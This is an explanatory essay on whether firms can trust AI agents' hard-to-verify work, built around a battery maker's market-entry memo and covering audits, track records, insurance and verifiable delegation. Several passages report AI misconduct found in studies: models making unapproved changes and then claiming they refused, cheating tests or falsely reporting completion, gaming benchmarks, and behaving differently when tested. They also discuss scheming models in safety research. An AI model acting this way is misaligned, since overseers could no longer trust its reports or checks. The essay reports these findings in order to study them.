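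Using different models is more helpful for revealing such choices than for correcting mistakes by majority vote. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, every agent running on Claude Opus chose one measure of market efficiency, while 87% of those running on Claude Sonnet chose another. But the agents tried fewer approaches than people had. All 150 fitted a trend line to the data, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study had used a different approach that no agent tried. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. A manager or analyst should still add to any list of choices the agents produce.

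Agents that see each other's work may come to agree without resolving their disagreement. Written reviews by other AI systems barely changed the spread of Gao and Xiao's results. When the researchers then showed the agents the five top-rated reports, many switched methods to copy them. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Managers should therefore collect every answer before letting any run see another's.

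### What should the managers do with a split?

Suppose six of ten new runs recommend entering the market and four recommend staying out. The managers could follow the majority, but they would learn more by finding out why the runs differ. They can have each run list its assumptions and then count them:

| Assumption | Runs for entry (6) | Runs against (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The government subsidy continues | 6 | 0 |
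| A rival cuts its price | 3 | 2 |
| Warehouses will buy the packs too | 4 | 2 |

The assumption about the subsidy separates the two groups perfectly. This could be luck, especially if the managers compare many assumptions. If they compare 20 unrelated assumptions, each shared by six runs, there is about a 9% chance that at least one will separate the groups perfectly. The managers can test whether the subsidy matters the same way as the sales threshold in the decision record, by telling five fresh runs that the subsidy will continue and five that it will end.

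If the recommendation depends on the subsidy, the managers can ask a person a much narrower question. Someone who follows the country's politics may know when parliament will vote on the subsidy, and the company could wait for the vote before committing money. Other disagreements come from preferences, such as how large a loss is acceptable. The board has to settle those, and the managers can then write its answer into the brief.

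If the groups don't differ in their assumptions, the options may be about equally good. In the earlier example, entering and licensing earned the same at sales of 16,000 packs a year, so runs could split between them, and the company would lose little by choosing either. But if the options differ greatly in profit and runs with the same assumptions still disagree, the recommendation is close to arbitrary and deserves little weight.

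The same list is useful when all ten runs agree, because the managers can check it for assumptions that every run made. If all ten assume that the subsidy continues, their agreement doesn't show what the company should do if the subsidy ends.

Listing the choices directly can also take less work than waiting for repeated runs to reveal them. Gao and Xiao had one agent list the choices in a published study and another reject those that were not defensible. A program then ran the main combinations of the remaining choices. Across ten studies, the share of defensible analyses that supported a study's main conclusion ranged from 0% to 78%. The published papers mostly didn't discuss the choices that could overturn their conclusions. The battery maker's spreadsheet can likewise calculate profit for all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no assumptions.

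### Cost and the preferred run

Repeated runs are cheap compared with repeated human work. The human study that Gao and Xiao imitated took 343 researchers and the equivalent of about 27 years of work. Their version used 450 agent runs, which took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, or roughly $3.50 each. Listing the choices directly cost a median of $56 per study. For the managers, the main burden is reading, since ten ten-page memos make 100 pages. They could ask nine of the runs for just one page each, with the recommendation, the sales forecast and the assumptions.

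They can also stop early if the first few runs agree. Ding found that stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer answers on average, with no increase in errors. This saves money because more runs would probably have given the same answer, whether or not that answer was right.

When an agent is easy to rerun, people can also keep only the answer they want. Suppose the agent recommends entry in 30% of runs. A manager who wants to enter and runs it up to five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one memo in favor. That memo may be well argued and accurately sourced, and a director who sees only that one can't tell that there were others.

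The wording of the instructions can also bias the results. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with different instructions. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But when the researchers strongly urged agents to find support for it, they did so 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the analyses by strongly urged agents and 23% of those by agents with neutral instructions. Rejecting these analyses only narrowed the gap, so checking each analysis separately isn't enough to remove the bias.

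Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts and the full range of results. The battery maker can do this on a small scale by fixing the prompt wording and the maximum number of runs before the first run, and having the software save every run. The memo to the board would then include a line such as "Six of ten runs produced a recommendation to enter, all based on the assumption that the subsidy continues."

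## Can a track record over many tasks replace checking each one?

Ten runs of the same brief show how much the agent's answers vary, but not how often they are right. The managers need a track record for that, meaning the measured results of one system over many comparable tasks. They can build one by thoroughly checking a random sample of the agent's work, or by waiting for outcomes, and then assume the rest of the work is right about as often. A patent lawyer who needs a full day to repeat one search can't repeat them all, but might manage one in ten.

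The battery maker has only one market-entry memo. But suppose it also gives the agent 600 smaller research tasks a year, such as patent searches, tariff questions and background checks on suppliers.

### What random audits can show

Suppose an auditor checks 60 of the 600 tasks at random and finds no serious fault. By the rule of three, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the tasks have a serious fault, but that could still mean nearly 30 faulty tasks.

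Checking only a sample of tasks is likely to miss rare, serious faults. If a year's work contains five such faults and an auditor checks one task in ten at random, the auditor has a 90% chance of missing each fault and about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a different kind of audit, in which staff at AI companies must explain AI-written work to an outsider. The table gives the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure. The 1% row extends the paper's calculation.

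| True failure rate | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Whether a 5% ceiling is good enough depends on what a fault costs. If a serious fault costs €2,000, a 5% rate costs an average of €100 a task, which is probably less than a thorough check. If a serious fault costs €1 million, the average is €50,000 a task, and the company should check every task.

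These figures hold only if the auditor notices every serious fault. If the auditor notices only 60% of them, the ceiling after 60 clean audits is about 8% instead of 5%. For work such as the memo's recommendation, where even a long review reveals little, clean audits provide almost no evidence about the fault rate.

Testing each kind of task once is weaker still. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), nine models carried out simulated office tasks in 2,128 runs, and a program then checked the database for damage. No model caused damage on every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the nine, made a change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs of one task, so a single test would have missed the problem 84% of the time. Models from one family sometimes made the forbidden change but reported that they had refused, so an auditor who read only their reports would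 have recorded a success.

### How many outcomes does a forecaster need?

Building a record from outcomes also takes more cases than most companies have. Suppose the managers want to show that one agent's Brier score is 0.02 better than another's. On any single question, the gap can be much larger and favor either agent. If one agent gives an event a 70% chance and the other gives it 60%, the first agent's score is better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't.

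If the gap typically varies by 0.1 per question, its average over n questions varies by 0.1/√n, which is 0.01 for 100 questions. An average gap of 0.02 is twice that, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. But a real advantage of 0.02 would fall short of that threshold in about half of all 100-question comparisons. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 200 questions.

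A company that enters four countries a year would need 25 years to collect 100 launch forecasts. It could ask several questions about each launch, but the answers would be correlated because the same recession or subsidy can affect them all. By the formula for correlated runs, 100 questions with an average correlation of only 0.05 provide about as much evidence as 17 independent ones.

### When does a record carry over?

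A good record on easy tasks can hide a bad one on hard tasks. Suppose 540 of the 600 tasks are tariff questions with a 1% fault rate and 60 are patent searches with a 20% fault rate. The overall fault rate is only 2.9%. A random sample of 60 tasks would include about six patent searches, and there is a 26% chance that all six would be sound. The managers should therefore sample each kind of task separately and keep a separate record for each.

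The sample also has to be random. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors pick some cases because they look risky, which finds more faults, but would keep a random portion to follow trends. The managers should calculate the fault rate from only the random cases, since including the risky ones would make the agent look worse than it is.

They also should not ask an AI system to draw the sample. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to send a random 1% of customer requests to a human reviewer. In one test, GPT-6 Sol chose 17 of 1,008 requests, all of them among the 18 whose identification numbers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Anyone who knew this and could choose the numbers could have avoided review. The other models rarely chose any requests. When the researchers attached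 a random number to each request, all four models followed it almost perfectly, so the company can have an ordinary program make the draw.

People and AI systems may also adapt to what auditors check. If staff know that the lawyer audits only patent searches, they may write careful briefs for those and careless ones for everything else. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which models detected that someone was testing them and behaved differently. Drawing the sample after the agent has delivered its work helps with both problems, because nothing in a task then shows that an auditor will check it. It doesn't help if the company keeps adjusting the agent's instructions to fix the faults auditors report while other faults go unnoticed.

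Finally, outcomes have to arrive soon enough to be useful. By the time the owner of a missed patent sues, the company is probably using a different agent. The company can build a record for the agent's patent searches and forecasts, but it can hardly build one for the agent's strategy advice, because the outcomes don't show whether the advice was good.

### What happens when the model changes?

Developers now update models faster than most companies can build a track record. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, between May and September 2026. If the battery maker's model changes every four months, its 60 audits a year leave only 20 for each version. Twenty clean audits would put the fault rate below 14%, compared with below 5% for 60 clean audits.

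Updates don't always improve the agent, so the company can't pool the audits. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models judge how relevant a text was to a search query. They kept the instructions the same and counted how often each model gave the same grade as a person. The table shows two of the updates, on one of the paper's two sets of queries.

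| Update | With a single set of instructions | With a rubric of questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash | 48.3% to 45.0% | 49.8% to 52.6% |

Both updates made the model worse with one set of instructions and better with the other. Chance variation between runs can't explain the Gemini changes, since repeating the test moved the results by less than 0.1 points. A track record therefore applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and task, and replacing the model can improve or worsen it.

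An update can also raise a model's average accuracy while breaking some answers it used to get right. In Sheng and Lu's *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), five updates to small open models all improved average accuracy. But on one set of programming problems, where the old versions had solved 121 to 296 problems, the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would predict which answers would break, but no single sign worked across all the tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, but this often lost about as many correct answers from the new model as it recovered from the old one.

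The battery maker can keep using the same version as long as the developer offers it. When it has to switch, it can run the new version on tasks it has already audited and look closely at every answer that changed. This takes less work than starting again, but the old tasks become a weaker test each time the company uses them to adjust its instructions.

More capable models are not necessarily much more dependable, either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and introduced technical faults. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. The researchers call for repeated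 testing over time, because databases and tools change even when the model doesn't.

These benchmark results don't show how often agents fail in daily use at a company. The battery maker's own audits may be its best available evidence of that.

### How do people come to trust an agent?

Tomašev and colleagues note that trust in automated systems is fragile and that people may withdraw it quickly after an unexpected error. One error usually doesn't justify losing that much trust. If the auditor finds one serious fault in 60 tasks instead of none, the ceiling on the fault rate rises from about 5% to about 8%. That may be a reason to audit more, but it is rarely a reason to stop using the agent, unless the fault was of a kind the company can't accept even once.

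For markets in which many agents offer their services, Tomašev and colleagues propose formal reputation systems. They define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as a private judgment about whether that history is good enough for a particular task. They describe three ways to record reputation:

- **A tamper-proof ledger** lists each task with its outcome, cost and quality.
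- **Signed credentials** let other parties vouch for a specific skill, such as translating legal documents.
- **Behavioural scores** rate how the agent worked, including how clearly it explained itself and whether it followed safety rules.

An agent could improve its standing on the ledger by accepting only easy tasks. Credentials for specific skills make this harder, because a good reputation on tariff questions wouldn't count towards patent searches. Rivals could also falsely report failures, or one operator could create many fake agents to vouch for each other.

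Under the proposal, an agent's freedom would depend on its record. A new agent would face spending limits and compulsory oversight, while one with a good reputation would work with little intervention. An agent whose reputation fell suddenly would automatically lose its permissions. The battery maker could use a simple version, for example by accepting the agent's supplier checks without review after 60 clean audits, but only for orders below €10,000.

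Tomašev and colleagues have not tested these systems, which have a weakness when work is hard to check. The ledger records the delegator's judgment of quality. If clients can't tell good strategy advice from bad, an agent that writes persuasive memos will build an excellent reputation whether or not its advice is good. The framework lowers an agent's reputation if someone later discovers an error, but with strategy advice that may never happen. An agent can also keep its reputation after the developer replaces the underlying model, if its name stays the same.

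### Can the company insure against a bad result?

An insurer that sells cover for AI errors has to estimate how often they will happen, and it loses money if the estimate is too low. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to price, insure and guarantee agents' work to become a main source of companies' value. A market for such insurance already exists, though most of it covers errors that somebody can measure.

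Slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe an insured AI model as "a portfolio of predictions with a statistical error rate". According to the slides, that rate can change when the model receives new kinds of input or when the world changes, much as an audit record can go out of date. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered *aiSure*, which covers unexpected errors in a model's everyday performance. The reinsurer says the product suits frequent, small losses that add up. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) describes a version for AI developers with up to 15 million euros or dollars of cover. According to The Royal Gazette, this version pays out when a system misses an accuracy target that the developer and its customer agreed in advance.

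Insurance of this kind may not pay out for a single disaster. The Stack reports that Armilla, an insurer that specialises in AI, was unlikely to pay for one incident and would instead look for a decline in performance, such as an error rate that rose from 5% to 15%. One ruinous mistake in 600 tasks might not qualify, because it is an error rate of only about 0.2%.

Armilla AI (2026) has since announced broader terms, with limits of up to $25 million per organisation. They cover claims arising from an agent's incorrect decisions, and losses to third parties from false statements, declining accuracy and "measurable underperformance". But this is liability insurance, which mainly covers harm to others. If the battery maker enters the wrong country on its agent's advice, it bears the loss itself. Munich Re offers cover for a company's own losses from AI errors, such as lost revenue, but the battery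 maker would still have to show that its agent's recommendation was an error.

The closest existing product to a guarantee on judgment comes from Barker, whose AI values luxury assets used as loan collateral. Barker pays the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re insures that promise. This works because a valuation is an amount of money that can be compared with a price. A similar guarantee could conceivably cover the memo's sales forecast, although the insurer would worry that the company might put less effort into selling once it was insured. It wouldn't work for the memo's recommendation, because nobody could calculate the difference to pay.

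Ordinary insurance may not fill the gap. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, reports that insurers have been adding AI exclusions to several kinds of policy ahead of 2026 renewals. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* points out that when an agent causes harm, the customer may blame the developer, and the developer may blame the customer's setup.

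Insurance can still improve the evidence. According to Fortune (2025), the start-up AIUC combines a technical standard, independent audits that try to make agents fail, and insurance policies priced according to the system's safety. A quote from such an insurer would give the battery maker an outside estimate of its agent's fault rate, but only for the kinds of failure the policy covers, which may not include a missed patent.

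### What does a good record mean for this memo?

A track record gives the agent's overall success rate, but the managers have to decide whether to rely on one memo. If 95% of the agent's past patent searches were sound, they can start from a 5% chance that this one is faulty. That figure is right only if this search is typical, and a search in a foreign register for a new battery chemistry is probably harder than most in the record.

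The agent may not be able to identify its own bad results. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated than earlier ones, but on the general research tasks they were no better at assigning higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones.

Evidence about the memo itself can move the estimate a long way. Suppose the search log shows that the agent skipped all the documents in Korean, and that past audits found this gap in 60% of faulty searches but only 10% of sound ones. The chance that this search is faulty then rises from 5% to 24%:

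0.05 × 0.60 / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24

With a launch at stake, the managers should have the lawyer search the Korean documents, however good the agent's average is.

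## Should delegation be limited to work that can be checked?

A lawyer can fill a gap in the patent search, but nobody can repair the recommendation that way. The managers have no track record to judge it by, and they would learn little from a longer review. They could refuse to give agents such work. That would keep the company out of what Catalini, Hui and Wu call the runaway-risk zone, where agents do work at low cost but checking it costs more than anyone can afford. But it would also rule out much of the work that managers most want help with.

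### Delegating only what someone can verify

The most developed proposal for a limit is "contract-first decomposition", part of a framework that Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in February 2026. A delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. Both sides agree on the check before the work starts, and an agent that can't supply the required evidence must decline the job.

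The attraction is that the delegator doesn't need to trust the agent. Payment depends on passing the check, so an agent gains nothing from work that only looks good, and an unknown agent can compete with an established one. The battery maker could apply the rule to much of its memo:

| Piece of the question | Check available before the decision |
|---|---|
| What tariff applies to battery packs? | Look it up |
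| What is the break-even price? | Recalculate it |
| Does a patent block the product? | Read any patent found; estimate the recall of the search |
| Will customers switch from their current supplier? | Run a trial in one city, which may not predict the whole market |
| Is the likely profit worth a small chance of ruin? | None |

The last piece can't be split further. Somebody has to weigh the other answers against each other and decide how much risk the company should take.

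Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, writing that subjective tasks can lead to disputes even with precise rubrics, and that hard-to-verify work needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. As a fallback, they propose arbitration. The agent deposits a bond before starting, and the delegator can challenge the result by depositing a matching one. If an automatic process can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI systems does.

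Arbitration deters bad work only if the panel can recognise it. Suppose the loser pays the winner €10,000 and the panel sides with the right party 60% of the time. A manager who is 80% sure that the advice is bad would win 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of such disputes, for an average gain of €1,200. The panel's fee could easily exceed that, so the manager would probably not challenge bad advice.

The framework also allows several agents to answer the same question, with a reward for those in the majority. This gives each agent a reason to predict the others' answers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Correlated errors weaken that evidence further.

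A company that applies the rule strictly must therefore leave the final judgment to its managers, whose judgment is no easier to check than the agent's. That is an improvement only if the managers judge better than the agent or there is some other reason for a person to decide.

### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues offer such a reason in their May 2026 paper on AI safety research. They examine a plan in which AI agents help work out how to make the next generation of AI safe. Each round ends with an estimate of the chance that the new model is not "scheming", meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps assess its successor.

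The paper assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming either, but argues that they could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, because the work depends on judgments that people make poorly. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it causes harm, so they have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and judge how much that reveals. They must then combine many results that may share a mistaken assumption.

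Human researchers face the same problems. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to catch:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is in a test.
- Agents share training data and methods, so their errors are more likely to coincide.
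- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have less time for each result and more hidden links to find.
- Solutions for very advanced AI may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

In most fields, later failures expose earlier mistakes. In AI safety, that failure might be the release of a dangerous model, so there may be no chance to correct the mistake. This makes the argument much stronger for AI safety than for the battery maker. If the battery maker lost its investment, other companies could still learn from the loss.

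The paper offers some evidence that agents misreport difficult work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. But researchers detected these cases, and nobody knows how often agents make errors that every reviewer misses. This part of the argument therefore relies more on reasoning than on measurement.

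Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers must train agents to do such research reliably before people delegate it to them, and they see gaps in both main approaches. One is to train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. But if people can't judge the harder task, they can't measure whether the skill has carried over. The other approach is to split the work into easier judgments, but combining those judgments remains a problem.

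One objection to the summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted on LessWrong was that people would discount AI-generated research because they know it contains errors, so millions of AI papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. Experts who have seen many bad papers may react this way, but in the experiment on agents' plans described earlier, people trusted flawed plans about as readily as sound ones. Even if readers did discount all AI papers, they still wouldn't know which ones were wrong.

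Another reader, who works on testing physical AI systems, thinks engineers can make part of the problem measurable by listing the situations that matter, then recording how many the tests covered and whether the system behaved acceptably in them. This would turn one large judgment into many smaller checks, though the reader accepts that no one can ever prove the list is complete.

### Research that a benchmark can grade

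Anthropic has tried automating safety research on problems where a score can show whether a method works. In the first of two experiments in 2026, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This imitates the problem of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers.

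Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. However, when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found shortcuts. On a set of maths problems, they noticed the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without using the weak teacher.

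In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They chose problems that already had public benchmarks, and cited Bowkis and colleagues' warning as one reason. Agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks for each problem, but not the test questions. The researchers kept a further benchmark hidden to test whether the improvements carried over.

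The improvements carried over for all ten problems, but not when the agents worked towards only one benchmark. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The agents also beat the proposals of 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison was uneven because the agents could learn from about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

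These experiments support limiting delegation to checkable work as a way of dividing labour between AI and people. Wen and colleagues argue that handing over well-specified problems frees researchers for vaguer ones that need human judgment. But the benchmarks can't show whether they cover what matters. Chen and colleagues call them only proxies for how a model will behave in use, and note that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, cites political bias as one example of what the study did not measure.

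### When measurement distorts the work

Limiting delegation to measurable work can shift attention away from work that is hard to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in 1991. If a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, a bonus for that task draws effort away from the other. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching good writing. When the unmeasured task matters enough, a fixed salary can work better than any bonus.

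For example, suppose an analyst has 40 hours for a market study, and the study's value equals the hours spent on figures multiplied by the hours spent on judgment. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. If a bonus for accurate figures leads the analyst to spend 36 hours on them, the value falls to 36 × 4 = 144, even though the figures are more accurate.

Training and rubrics can affect an agent much as a salary affects an employee. For example, the model trained on medical rubrics gave more complete but less accurate answers. Managers may also change their behaviour if they can delegate only questions with checkable answers. They may commission ten studies of market size and never ask whether batteries are still the right business.

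However, Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also supports limiting delegation to work that can be checked. They found that putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another can keep strong incentives for the first from drawing effort away from the second. The battery maker could give agents the measurable work and leave the rest to people. This works only if those people have time for it and the company doesn't judge them by how many agent tasks they complete.

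Work can also pass a check and still be unsafe. Another reader of Bowkis and colleagues' summary recalls aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. The engineers had verified the software but had not asked whether pilots would understand what it was doing.

### Trusting experts nobody can check

People already rely on doctors, lawyers and mechanics whose work they can't judge. Economists call such services credence goods. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, explain that a customer may know afterwards that the car works, but not whether it needed such an expensive repair. The seller can do too much, do too little, or charge for work they didn't do.

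This reliance has drawbacks. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Markets for expert advice therefore show that people can get by without checking the advice, but not that they get good value from it.

To find out what makes these markets work, Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment in which 936 people played sellers and customers under 16 sets of rules. In some versions, sellers were liable, meaning they had to provide a treatment good enough to solve the customer's problem. In others, customers could verify which treatment they had received, though not whether they had needed it. Liability had a crucial effect on the market's efficiency and verifiability had little or none, although standard theory predicted that either rule would make the market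 efficient. Letting sellers build a reputation also made little difference. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient when sellers were not liable.

A search log gives the battery maker the same kind of verifiability, because it records what the agent did but not whether that was enough. The experiment suggests that the company would benefit more from a supplier that faces consequences for bad work than from the log. The main objection to comparing an agent with a doctor is that a doctor can lose a licence or a lawsuit, while an agent has nothing to lose.

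The AI's developer could accept liability instead. But the rules of the experiment forced sellers to provide adequate treatment, while outside the experiment somebody has to prove that a seller didn't. A car owner can show a court that the car won't start, but the battery maker would have no similar way to prove that the strategy advice it received was bad.

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) put AI systems into a similar game. Each customer had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and solving it was worth 10. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 and solved both kinds of problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small kind. Giving each customer the right treatment would create an average gain of 10 − 4 = 6, while always using the cheap one would create only 5 − 2 = 3.

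When AI systems acted as both sellers and customers without liability, no transaction succeeded, because the sellers priced aggressively and the customers didn't trust them. Markets of people did much better, since some sellers were honest and customers were willing to take a chance. But when human sellers could delegate to an AI, choose its objective and disclose that objective to customers, the markets outperformed purely human ones. Customers could rely on the disclosure because the experiment enforced it. A company buying an agent has no comparable assurance about the agent's goals. The experiment was also a game about profit, so it doesn't show that an agent writing a memo would cheat.

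Human experts also share unwritten standards with their clients, and clients know that people make mistakes when they are tired, hurried or out of their depth. But an otherwise excellent page from an agent can contain a mistake that no competent analyst would make. Polished writing used to be some evidence of care, but as Cunningham explains, once AI makes it easy to produce, readers learn less from it and have to rely more on reputation.

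### The cost of refusing

Refusing an agent's help may still leave the company worse off. The alternative may be a consultant whose advice is equally hard to check, or a guess by managers who have never sold anything abroad. In the medical test described earlier, physicians did better with a language model's help than without it, even though they sometimes followed wrong advice.

In the earlier example of the employer and the worker, the employer gained from unchecked delegation only if the AI succeeded more than about 70% of the time. Banning it would lower the employer's payoff from 8.8 to 6.3 at an 80% success rate but raise it from 4.9 to 6.3 at 65%, though the work can't be checked in either case. The battery maker doesn't know which case it is in, and that uncertainty, rather than the lack of a check, is the best reason for caution.

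### Will better tools make the limit unnecessary?

Any limit based on what can be checked today will change as checks improve. Cunningham predicted in December 2025 that documents would start to come with checklists on which several AI systems confirm that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent, the central idea is new and the writing is readable. He also recommends asking an AI for both an answer and a way to verify it. If checking becomes easy enough, he expects credentials to matter less, because readers could test an unknown author's work directly.

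*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) argues that using one AI model to check another is circular when checking is nearly as hard as doing the task. To verify a translation, for example, a checker more or less has to translate the text again. A second attempt can still be useful, even though the second model isn't a privileged judge. Suppose two systems each read the correct figure from a badly scanned document 80% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over ten wrong figures. When they agree, they are right 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.004) ≈ 99% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree.

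Cunningham's checklist would help the managers with the facts and calculations in the memo, but it has no obvious entry for whether entering the market is wise.

Agents can also help develop better checks. Carlsmith (2025) suggests in *Can we safely automate alignment research* using them for experiments that test and improve ways of evaluating AI. A company could first delegate work it can check, including work on better checks, and then expand what it delegates as those checks prove reliable.

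### Rules between a ban and a free hand

One compromise is to base the decision on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine, reversible tasks and require case-by-case approval for critical ones. The battery maker might act on unchecked advice to run a €200,000 trial in one city, but not to spend €10 million on a national launch. The managers don't need to know the agent's success rate to apply this rule, because they have limited the loss in advance.

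Small permissions can add up, though, so the company should also limit the total value of the agent's orders. If the agent can place 600 orders of up to €10,000 each, one mistaken belief about a supplier could put up to €6 million at risk. The company should also consider what it could lose by waiting, since a rival may sign an exclusive contract with the only good distributor during the trial.

Another rule is to delegate only work that the delegator was once able to do. A former patent searcher is more likely to notice a strange choice of database than someone who has never run a search. But the rule is too strict, since it would stop a battery maker from hiring a lawyer or a patient from seeing a surgeon. Skills also fade without practice, which leaves people unprepared for the rare crises that agents can't handle, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an agent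 could have done. The battery maker could give its staff 30 of its 600 research tasks a year, which would also provide human results to compare with the agent's.

The most common compromise is to let AI advise and a person decide. This protects people only if the person deciding can tell good advice from bad. Suppose 30% of an agent's recommendations are bad, and a director approves 90% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones. Then 29% of the approved recommendations are still bad. The director's review has barely reduced the share of bad recommendations, so in practice the agent is making the decisions.

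Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for an arrangement in which a person takes the blame for a system they don't really control. They propose making approval harder when a decision is uncertain, for example by requiring a written justification, while letting routine work through so that reviewers don't tire.

A person who can't judge the advice may still have a decision to make. Few patients can assess a surgeon's estimate that an operation has a 5% risk of death, but the patient should decide whether to take that risk. Likewise, the board can decide how large a loss the company should risk, even if it can't tell whether the agent has estimated the loss correctly. For this to work, the memo has to present the estimate separately from the choice. A bare recommendation to enter combines the two, so a director who approves it may accept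 the agent's attitude to risk without noticing.

Formal human approval can be empty, and European data protection law takes this into account. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect individuals. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides. The law doesn't cover a company choosing a market, but it is useful to apply the same test there by asking whether the directors would ever have chosen differently from the agent.

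### What people who sign AI-assisted work must do

Courts and professional bodies have mostly left people free to use AI for work that is hard to check, while holding whoever signs it responsible. A lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it has a proper basis. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and standing by them after others questioned them. In June 2025, the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings.

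Those lawyers skipped an easy check, since anyone can look up whether a case exists. For less obvious cases, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, advises that how much a lawyer must review depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to reread every contract in a large set. The opinion thus allows a track record to replace some individual checks, but the lawyer remains responsible for the result.

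Auditors have long had to rely on specialists, such as property valuers, whose work they couldn't do themselves. International auditing standards require auditors to assess the specialist's competence and objectivity, and whether the work is adequate for the audit. The auditor keeps sole responsibility for the audit opinion. An auditor can question a valuer about assumptions and methods without being able to value the property. A manager can question an AI agent in the same way, though its answers may not reflect how it reached its conclusion.

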